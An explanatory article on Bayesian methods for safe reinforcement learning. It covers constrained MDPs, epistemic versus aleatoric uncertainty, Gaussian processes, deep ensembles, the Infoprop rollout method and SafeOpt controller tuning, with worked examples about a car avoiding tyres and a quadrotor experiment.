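# Bayesian methods for safe reinforcement learning in real-world use: how uncertainty is turned into caution, and how well it has worked

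## Why does a learning controller need to know what it does not know?

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, measures the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. Bayesian methods use probabilities to track how uncertain the controller still is about the machine it operates. Engineers combine the two because the effects of an untried action are uncertain and, on physical equipment, some of those effects are irreversible.

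*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car that must learn to reach a goal without hitting the tyres in its way. At each moment the car has a state, such as its position, heading and speed. The controller picks an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The car then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, perhaps the distance gained towards the goal. The controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. The controller does not know these transition probabilities at the start. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

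The car can learn during use, alternating between driving and updating its policy, so that its own choices determine what data it gets. Or it can learn from a fixed set of records of someone else's drives, with no chance to try anything itself. Learning from records avoids risking the equipment during training, but the new policy will usually steer the car into situations that the earlier driver never encountered. This mismatch is called distribution shift. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the further a policy departs from the one that produced the data, the more likely a model built on those data is to be wrong.

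### Trial and error on equipment that can break

Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other, much as a video game can restart after a crash. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give industrial examples in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can permanently damage the hardware, and exceeding a pressure limit once in a chemical plant may cause an explosion.

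A learner has difficulty avoiding harmful actions before it has found out which actions are harmful. Vignola and colleagues call every interaction, even driving that is meant to be routine, exploratory while the dynamics remain uncertain.

One way to reduce the number of trials on the real car is to fit a model of its dynamics to data and train the policy in that model. But the optimiser compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, which may be high because the policy is good or because the model happens to overrate it. Suppose that 100 routes through the tyres are equally good, and that the model misjudges each one independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring route will look about 2.5 points better than it is, on average. This overestimate grows as the optimiser compares more routes.

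Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes the policy as earning "artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment". The car, for example, might steer for a gap between two tyres because the model predicts that it is wide enough, even though the model has hardly any data from that part of the track.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

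$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

so that the model prefers the worse one. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a reversal always exists once the set of policies is rich enough to allow small continuous adjustments. The exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and degenerate cases in which every policy scores the same.

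The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. Small, rare reversals probably don't matter much for safety, according to the paper. How large a reversal can be depends on how far ahead the controller plans. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most $\delta$, no reversal exceeds roughly $\delta H^2$, where $H$ is the effective number of steps. With $\delta = 0.0001$, this limit is 0.01 at ten steps and 1 at a hundred.

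*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) lists several remedies. Engineers can, for example, collect more real data wherever the policy exploits the model and retrain, or they can represent the model's uncertainty and take account of it. Retraining works well where a failed trial does little harm, but for the car it may mean hitting the tyre first. An uncertainty estimate can help before anyone drives the route, because it separates predictions based on data from those that are little better than guesses.

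### Three meanings of "safe"

To state a safety limit, researchers add a second signal to the Markov decision process. Besides the reward $r$, each step now yields a cost $c \ge 0$, for example 1 whenever the car touches a tyre and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, and its standard form is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

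A designer could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward, but would then have to guess the weight, and the resulting policy might still exceed the limit.

In the formula above, "safe" means that the expected total cost stays below $d$. A chance constraint instead requires that the probability of a run containing any violation stay below a small number $\delta$. A hard constraint allows no violation at any step, with probability one.

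The expected-cost limit is the most popular of the three and the easiest to misread. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A policy completes 90 runs at zero cost and 10 runs at a cost of 100 each. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one run in ten costs four times the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst 10% of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. However, the mean cost across all runs was also over the limit in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, so those policies failed by the ordinary standard too. In the exception, which used constrained policy optimisation, the mean cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but the worst 10% of runs averaged 139. That policy also earned very little reward.

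Limiting expected cost can also satisfy a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping that expected number at 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%. But capping the probability at 1% does not keep the expected number at or below 0.01. A car that strays among the tyres in one run out of 100, and stays there for 50 steps, has a 1% chance of violation but an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for humanoid robots and drones, where the natural requirement is often a limit on the probability of a collision during a run.

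Small probabilities are hard to check by experiment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that rare violations may not appear in ordinary trials. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs will get through 100 test runs without a failure about 90% of the time.

Hard constraints can change what the policy has to observe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, limit every run to a fixed number of units of damage. In their small example, going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The best behaviour is to go left until the allowance is gone, then right. A policy that observes only the physical state cannot do this, because the state looks the same every time. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining allowance to the state.

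Claims of safety therefore need careful reading. Vignola and colleagues, for example, prove that with high probability their method stays safe throughout learning, but by "safe" they mean that its expected cost stays within a limit. An individual run can still go badly.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty that they cannot

The car may skid because loose gravel behaves differently on each pass, or because nobody has measured the grip on this stretch. The gravel causes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself that remains however much data the controller collects. The unmeasured grip causes epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce.

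Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a pair of experiments. Run one policy many times on a single, fixed system, and the scatter in the results is aleatoric. Then draw many candidate systems from the controller's current beliefs, average the results within each, and compare the averages. The scatter between them is epistemic. If $G$ is the total reward of a run and $\theta$ stands for the unknown properties of the system, the two parts add up:

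$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[G\mid\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

A 1% chance of a skid can mean very different things for a fleet of cars repeating the same manoeuvre. If the risk comes entirely from loose gravel, about one car in 100 will skid. If it comes from a 1% chance that the grip is far too low for the manoeuvre, then most likely no car will skid, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will.

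Bayesian inference is a way of keeping the books on epistemic uncertainty. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that expresses what the designer assumes beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the observed data and rescales the product, which gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

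Suppose that, under the prior, all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible for the probability of a skid on a fast line between two tyres. After $n$ passes without a skid, the predicted probability of a skid on the next pass is $1/(n+2)$. If a human driver's records show eight passes without a skid, this probability is 10%.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior. A designer who began with the equivalent of 99 clean passes and one skid would get 0.9% from the same eight observations. Designers still need some prior assumptions because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, no policy can be certified safe without assuming something about the unknown dynamics.

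### Why a Bayesian controller is not automatically cautious

In theory, the ideal way for a controller to act on a posterior is to treat its beliefs as part of the state, much as Castellano and colleagues did with the damage allowance. Each action then both moves the car and changes what the controller will believe afterwards. This enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and its best policy accounts for both the reward from an action and the value of the information it brings. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes this policy as the best course of action relative to the agent's prior belief.

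Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is infeasible for most problems. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that the number of combinations of state and belief grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten physical states and twenty steps, there are on the order of $10^{20}$ combinations.

The ideal agent still maximises expected reward, so expected gains can outweigh expected harm. Suppose a clean pass on the fast line scores 3 points, a skid into the tyres loses 10, and a slow detour always scores 1. If the chance of a skid is 10%, the fast line has an expected value of $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 10 = 1.7$, so the agent chooses it over the detour. A 1% limit on the probability of harm would rule out the fast line.

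An agent that accounts for the value of information may take more risk. Suppose the records contain only four passes, all clean. The predicted chance of a skid is then one in six, and the fast line is worth about 0.83, so the detour is better for a single run. With three runs left and a car that can continue after a skid, the fast line is the better first choice, because a clean pass would raise its expected value to 1.14 on each of the remaining two.

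Caution has to come from something else, such as a constraint on harm, like the 1% limit, or pessimism. Pessimism means judging an action by the worst outcome that the posterior still leaves plausible. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a percentile version, which finds the level that each policy's expected return exceeds with, say, 95% posterior probability, and chooses the policy with the highest level. After eight clean passes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a skid is 28%, and at that rate the fast line is worth about −0.7.

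| Decision rule | Fast line after 8 clean passes | Clean passes needed to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value in a single run | Accepted (1.7 against 1) | 5 |
| Highest value at the 95% bound | Rejected (−0.7 against 1) | 17 |
| At most 1% predicted chance of a skid | Rejected (10%) | 98 |

All three rules use the same data, prior and posterior.

This kind of pessimism guards only against what the controller does not know. If engineers had measured the chance of a skid at exactly 5%, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, and the pessimistic rule would accept the fast line at a value of 2.35, although the 1% limit would still forbid it. The range of possibilities the rule considers must also be limited. If it included everything this posterior does not strictly exclude, the worst case would be a certain skid, and no number of clean passes would change the decision. Ghavamzadeh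 and colleagues call the unbounded version useless for priors of this type.

Some methods treat uncertainty as a reason to explore rather than a reason for caution. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a family of optimistic algorithms that steer a learner towards the regions it knows least, because it can learn most there.

Under the 1% limit in the last row of the table, the car cannot take the fast line until it has made 98 clean passes on it. The evidence therefore has to come from slower passes or wider gaps, which requires a model that can generalise from one action to similar ones and estimate how far that generalisation can be trusted. Gaussian processes and neural ensembles are the two usual choices.

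## How does a controller estimate its own uncertainty?

The simplest way to build a posterior is to count outcomes. The predicted skid probability of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ clean passes comes from counting two kinds of pass, and the same method works with more than two outcomes. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to systems with finitely many states. For each state and action, their controller keeps one number per possible next state, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$. The starting values express the prior, and the controller adds one to $\alpha_j$ each time the action leads to state $j$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. With $\alpha_0$ for their sum, the posterior mean and variance of the transition probability $p_j$ are

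$$\mathbb{E}[p_j]=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_j)=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

Suppose a pass can end cleanly, with a harmless skid, or with a crash into the tyres, and each outcome starts with a count of 1. After eight clean passes, the counts are 9, 1 and 1. The predicted chance of hitting the tyres is 9%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Counts of 90, 10 and 10 would give the same 9% but a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

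A controller that used only the mean would treat these two cases alike. Mitta and colleagues therefore estimate both the mean and the variance of the risk of entering an unsafe state within several steps. From these they calculate an upper bound on the risk using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far above the mean. For a single step in this example, the 95% bound is 45% with the small counts and 21% with the large ones. The bound is loose because the inequality must hold for distributions of any shape, and the exact bound for the small counts is 26%.

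Counting treats every combination of state and action separately. Eight clean passes through one gap give no information about a gap one centimetre wider.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses measurements at one input to inform predictions at nearby inputs. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k(z,z')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $z$ and $z'$, so it expresses how much a measurement at one should change the prediction at the other.

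In a model of the car, $z$ is a state together with an action, and the function gives one coordinate of the next state. Vignola and colleagues use a separate Gaussian process for each coordinate, with the standard posterior mean and variance:

$$\mu_n(z)=\mu(z)+\mathbf{k}(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-\mu(\mathbf{Z})\big)$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z)$$

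$\mu(z)$ is the prediction before any data, $\mathbf{Z}$ lists the recorded inputs, and $\mathbf{y}$ lists the outcomes measured at those inputs. The vector $\mathbf{k}(z)$ holds the covariance between $z$ and each recorded input, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the recorded inputs. The noise variance is $\sigma_w^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The mean is the prior prediction plus a weighted sum of that prediction's errors on the recorded data. The variance is its prior value, $k(z,z)$, minus a reduction due to the data. Far from the data, the entries of $\mathbf{k}(z)$ approach zero, so the reduction shrinks and the variance returns to its prior value. The variance formula does not include the measured outcomes $\mathbf{y}$, so with a fixed kernel, a surprising measurement changes the prediction but does not make the model less certain.

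A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(z,z')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the prior standard deviation and $\ell$ is the length scale, the distance over which function values stay strongly related. Suppose an engineer measures the car's sideways drift in a bend once, at 10 metres per second. The prior standard deviation is 100 cm and the measurement noise is 10 cm. The posterior standard deviation then depends on speed and length scale as follows.

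| Speed | Length scale 2 m/s | Length scale 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 11 m/s | 48 cm | 26 cm |
| 12 m/s | 80 cm | 48 cm |
| 16 m/s | 100 cm | 95 cm |

With the same data, doubling the length scale nearly halves the uncertainty at 11 m/s, because a longer length scale assumes a smoother function. If the tyres lose their grip abruptly at 10.5 m/s, the longer length scale gives a narrow interval around the wrong value. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that common kernels are poorly suited to discontinuous dynamics, which are typical of robots that make and break contact with objects. Engineers usually fit the length scale to the data, but that helps only if the data include the abrupt change.

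The controller sets a confidence bound a multiple of the standard deviation above or below its mean prediction, and safety proofs depend on how large that multiple is.

The method's need for computation and data limits it to small problems. It requires inverting a matrix with one row per measurement, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. A car that logs its state 100 times a second produces 60,000 records in ten minutes, which gives a matrix with 3.6 billion entries. Approximations can shrink the matrix, but high-dimensional systems also need more data. If five length scales span the range of each input, the number of regions to learn about grows from 25 with two inputs to nearly ten million with ten.

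Chua and colleagues compared a Gaussian process method with their neural ensemble on four simulated tasks. The Gaussian process method did slightly better on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, but required too much computation to run on the other three.

### From Bayesian networks to ensembles

Neural networks handle large data sets and abrupt changes better, but an ordinary network outputs a prediction with no sign of how far the input lies from its training data. A Bayesian neural network addresses this by placing a prior on the network's weights $\theta$. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over weights, and the prediction is an average over that posterior:

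$$p(y\mid z,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[p(y\mid z,\theta)\big]\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid z,\theta_m).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ are weights sampled approximately from the posterior. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, as *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) notes. For networks of practical size, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so it has to be approximated. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it, Markov chain Monte Carlo collects samples by moving step by step through the space of weights, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time.

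Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, warn that the quality of a Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates depends on the quality of the approximation and the prior. A prior chosen for convenience can give unreasonable results, and a sensible prior over millions of weights is hard to specify. They propose training several ordinary networks instead.

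Chua and colleagues adapted this idea to control, using an ensemble of five networks. From a data set of $N$ transitions, they drew $N$ at random with replacement for each network. Some transitions were drawn more than once, so each network saw only about 63% of the distinct transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this resampling made their predictions worse, so they trained every network on all the data and relied on random starting weights and a random order of examples to make the networks differ.

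Each network outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(z)$ and a variance $\sigma_\theta^2(z)$ for the next state. For one measured outcome $y$, training minimises

$$\frac{\log\sigma_\theta^2(z)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_\theta(z))^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2(z)}.$$

The second term is large when the error is large compared with the predicted variance. The first term grows with the variance, which stops a network from lowering its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error.

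With $M$ networks, the combined prediction has mean $\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m$ and variance

$$\sigma_*^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the same split for total reward, with candidate systems in place of the five networks. Suppose the networks predict the car's clearance from the nearest tyre, and each outputs a standard deviation of 5 cm.

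| | Familiar stretch | Unfamiliar stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Five predicted means (cm) | 42, 38, 40, 41, 39 | 60, 20, 45, 5, 70 |
| Average prediction | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| Aleatoric variance | 25 cm² | 25 cm² |
| Epistemic variance | 2 cm² | 590 cm² |
| Combined standard deviation | 5.2 cm | 24.8 cm |

The predicted clearance is the same on both stretches. At two standard deviations below that prediction, the car would clear the tyre by about 30 cm on the familiar stretch but overlap it by 10 cm on the unfamiliar one.

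Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if they were random draws from a Gaussian posterior, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample value. The aleatoric part is also unreliable away from the training data, where a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values, according to Chua and colleagues. Still, on their three harder tasks, ensembles with both kinds of uncertainty outperformed single networks and ensembles without a predicted variance.

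### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative. It specifies no prior and does not sample from a posterior during training. Whether the result can still be interpreted as Bayesian matters for safety, because a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of harm" makes sense only if the spread of predictions corresponds to a probability.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks is approximately Bayesian. A Bayesian prediction averages over all the networks that fit the data. Separate training runs tend to end in different regions of well-fitting weights, so averaging a few of the resulting networks may come closer to the Bayesian prediction than a formally Bayesian method that stays in one region.

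Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) go further in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* and prove that an ensemble can perform exact Bayesian averaging. Suppose all five networks fit the training data equally well, and as well as any network of that design could. Suppose also that the prior gives each of them a probability of one fifth and every other network zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each fifth by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and the ensemble average is the exact Bayesian prediction. No other prior makes the observed data more probable.

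The proof is correct, but it is of little use to a safety engineer. Such a prior can only come from the data after training, and it rules out every network except the five, so it does not express what anyone believed about the car beforehand.

Critics look instead at what sets the size of the disagreement. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses a linear model with more parameters than data points, trained from random starting weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. If the true weights follow a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, then

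$$\text{ensemble variance}=\alpha^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance}=\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of the input $x$ that lies in directions the training data never covered. The two agree only if $\alpha$ happens to equal $\tau$. Starting weights twice as large double the apparent standard deviation without any change in the evidence. The factor $\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$ appears on both sides, however, so in this simple model the ensemble does rank inputs correctly from familiar to unfamiliar.

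Even the ranking may fail in models closer to real networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the fixed layers produce Gaussian features, the ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process. With more realistic features, this is generally no longer true. The variance then measures how far a network's prediction is, on average, from that of an infinitely wide network, so it reflects the effect of enlarging the network rather than of adding data.

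An ensemble is Bayesian only in a loose sense. Disagreement among its models can be a useful warning, but engineers have to check how large the disagreement is against real outcomes before they treat it as a probability.

Young also objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, because where the data come from matters. Any number of laps on dry asphalt may fail to reveal the car's grip on ice, which a single lap on ice could settle. Young proves that such cases exist with an example in which unlimited training data carry no information about the quantity of interest, but one observation from elsewhere reveals it. A cautious controller may be unable to make that observation safely.

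### Carrying uncertainty through many steps

To judge a policy, the controller has to predict a whole run, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. Methods that include uncertainty in these predictions historically start with PILCO, an algorithm that Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011. It fits a Gaussian process to the recorded data and passes the whole predicted distribution, instead of a single best guess, on to the next step. Because a Gaussian passed through a nonlinear model does not stay Gaussian, PILCO replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a step that *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) describes as moment matching. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost of the predicted run, tries it on the machine, and refits the model to the old and new data together.

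PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole hinged to a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, according to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015). However, moment matching can place the mean on an outcome that won't happen. If the car will pass a tyre on either the left or the right, the matched Gaussian has its mean on the tyre.

Chua and colleagues avoid this with trajectory sampling, which simulates individual trajectories. The method starts 20 imaginary copies of the car from the current state. At each step, it picks one of the five networks at random for each copy and draws that copy's next state from the network's prediction. In another version, each copy keeps the same network for the whole run.

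The version that switches networks has become standard. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version overstates the system's randomness, because it treats the networks' disagreement as additional noise. Suppose real noise pushes the car sideways at each step, independently, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the networks' means also scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position is 10 cm in reality but 14 cm in the simulation.

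The simulation also understates how far a persistent error could carry the car, because switching networks lets most of the errors cancel out. If each copy kept its network, and that network were wrong by the same amount at every step, the standard deviation after 100 steps would be about 100 cm.

In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, the choice between such schemes mattered much less than the choice of model. Their controller replans after every step, which probably limits the damage from bad long-range predictions. Distorted trajectories do more harm when an algorithm stores them to train a policy.

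Frauenknecht and colleagues designed Infoprop to keep the disagreement out of the simulated motion and record it separately. For a single state coordinate and $M$ networks, each step works as follows.

1. Combine the predictions into one estimate of the real system, giving more weight to networks with a smaller variance: $\bar\sigma^2=\big(\frac1M\sum_m 1/\sigma_m^2\big)^{-1}$ and $\bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m/\sigma_m^2$.
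2. Measure the disagreement, $\sigma_\Delta^2=\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$.
3. Pick a network at random and draw a next state $\hat s$ from its prediction, as in trajectory sampling.
4. Treat $\hat s$ as a noisy measurement of the real next state, and correct it with the update rule of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy sensors. With $K=\bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2)$, the corrected mean is $\tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and the remaining variance is $\tilde\sigma^2=(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$. Draw the simulated next state from this Gaussian.
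5. Compute the entropy of the same Gaussian, $H=\frac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2)-\log_2\Delta z$, where $\Delta z$ is the resolution at which differences matter. This is the information lost in the step, in bits.
6. Stop the trajectory if $H$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda_1$, or if the sum of $H$ over all steps so far exceeds a second threshold $\lambda_2$.

Averaged over many draws of $\hat s$, the simulated state has variance $\bar\sigma^2$, so disagreement no longer widens the distribution. In the clearance example, if the sampled clearance is 50 cm, it is 10 cm above average. On the familiar stretch, $K$ is 0.93, so Infoprop treats most of the difference as real noise and continues from about 49 cm, with a remaining standard deviation of 1.4 cm. On the unfamiliar stretch, $K$ is 0.04, so most of the difference counts as model error and the corrected mean is 40.4 cm, with a remaining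 standard deviation of 4.9 cm. At a resolution of 1 cm, the step loses 2.5 bits on the familiar stretch and 4.3 bits on the unfamiliar one.

The formula can understate how much the networks disagree, because the remaining variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ can never exceed the estimated noise $\bar\sigma^2$. If all five networks output a standard deviation of 1 cm on the unfamiliar stretch, instead of 5 cm, the loss would be only about 2 bits, less than on the familiar stretch, even though the predicted clearances would still range from 5 to 70 cm.

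Frauenknecht and colleagues set both thresholds by computing $H$ for each real recorded transition. They use the 99th percentile as $\lambda_1$, so a trajectory stops when it reaches a state where the model is much less certain than it is on the training data. For $\lambda_2$ they use 100 times the 1st percentile, so a trajectory can run for about 100 steps if every prediction is among the model's most certain. If the state has several coordinates, crossing the threshold in any one of them stops the trajectory.

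On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Infoprop trajectories ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution, while two earlier methods stopped after 10 or 11 steps and produced more outliers. On the main benchmark tasks, policies trained with Infoprop matched or outperformed those trained with the better of the two earlier methods. On a simulated humanoid, however, learning became unstable late in training. On the hopping robot, a stricter $\lambda_1$ improved the simulated data, but returns fluctuated until adding layer normalisation to the policy-learning networks stabilised them.

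The stopping rules can also help with safety checks. A later overview, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), proposes counting any simulated departure from the well-known region as a failure, alongside physical failures such as a crash. A policy then cannot pass the check by steering into states where the model's predictions are unreliable.

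Infoprop assumes that, wherever the controller uses the model, the networks do not underestimate the real noise and their combined prediction is right on average. If all five networks make the same mistake, they agree, so $\sigma_\Delta^2$ stays small and neither threshold stops the trajectory.

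## How can a machine's settings be tuned without an unsafe trial?

Gaussian processes suit small problems, and tuning a machine is often one. A car's steering controller, for example, may follow a fixed formula with two adjustable numbers, which set how sharply the car turns back towards its planned line and how strongly the controller damps that turn. The policy is then a pair of numbers. Each trial is a complete run with one pair and gives one measurement of performance and one of each quantity that has a safety limit, such as the smallest distance to a tyre.

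Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pair to try. The ordinary version can choose any pair, including one that crashes the car. Safe Bayesian optimisation chooses only from pairs that the model predicts are safe. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), the most popular way to identify these pairs uses confidence bounds. Sui and colleagues introduced this method in 2015 in the SafeOpt algorithm.

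### One step of SafeOpt

The search starts from at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe, even if it performs badly. They can often find one in simulation or from experience, according to Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Let $g(a)$ be the safety value of setting $a$, which must stay above 0. After each trial, the algorithm computes a pessimistic bound for every setting on a grid,

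$$l(a)=\mu(a)-2\sigma(a),$$

and it may next try only settings where $l(a)\ge 0$. These settings form the safe set.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the first trial measures a safety value of 1. For a setting whose kernel similarity to the tested one is $k$, the Gaussian process then gives a posterior mean of $\mu=k/1.01$ and a posterior variance of $\sigma^2=1-k^2/1.01$.

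| Similarity to the tested setting | Predicted safety value | Standard deviation | Lower bound | May SafeOpt try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.00 | Only just |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.42 | No |

The model predicts that the last setting is safe by a wide margin, but with about a 10% chance that it is unsafe, so SafeOpt does not try it yet.

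With a squared-exponential kernel, the edge of the safe set lies 0.46 length scales from the tested setting. If the second trial is just inside that edge and measures 0.8, the edge moves out to about 0.85 length scales. The setting with similarity 0.80, if it lies in the same direction, now has a lower bound of 0.33, so SafeOpt may try it. If the second trial had measured 0.2 instead, the model would have predicted a value slightly below 0 for that setting, and SafeOpt would have left it out of the safe set.

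SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of settings within the safe set. The first contains settings that could still be the best, because their optimistic performance bound is at least as high as the best pessimistic bound found so far. The second contains settings that could enlarge the safe set if a trial gave a good safety measurement. The algorithm tries the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups. Early trials therefore tend to fall near the edge of the safe set, and later ones alternate between the edge and the most promising region. StageOpt, a variant used in spinal-cord therapy, finishes expanding the safe set before it starts to optimise.

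Two standard deviations give limited protection over a long search. A setting at the edge has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, according to the model. Over 30 such trials with independent errors, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50%. The proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues covers the whole sequence of trials, but it needs a larger multiplier that grows with the data. They think that multiplier may be too conservative for experiments, and they used a constant 2 in their first one. Later critics say this kind of shortcut forfeits the guarantee.

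They also fixed the kernel before the experiments began. Because the algorithm chooses its own data, a kernel fitted to that data may give intervals that do not contain the true function.

### Experiments on a quadrotor

In the original SafeOpt, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to several separate measures of safety. Each has its own confidence bounds, and a setting enters the safe set only if the pessimistic bound on every measure meets that measure's limit.

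They tested both versions on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two gains in its position controller. The only limit was a minimum level of performance. The search range deliberately included gains that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a setting that performed below the minimum, and it found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

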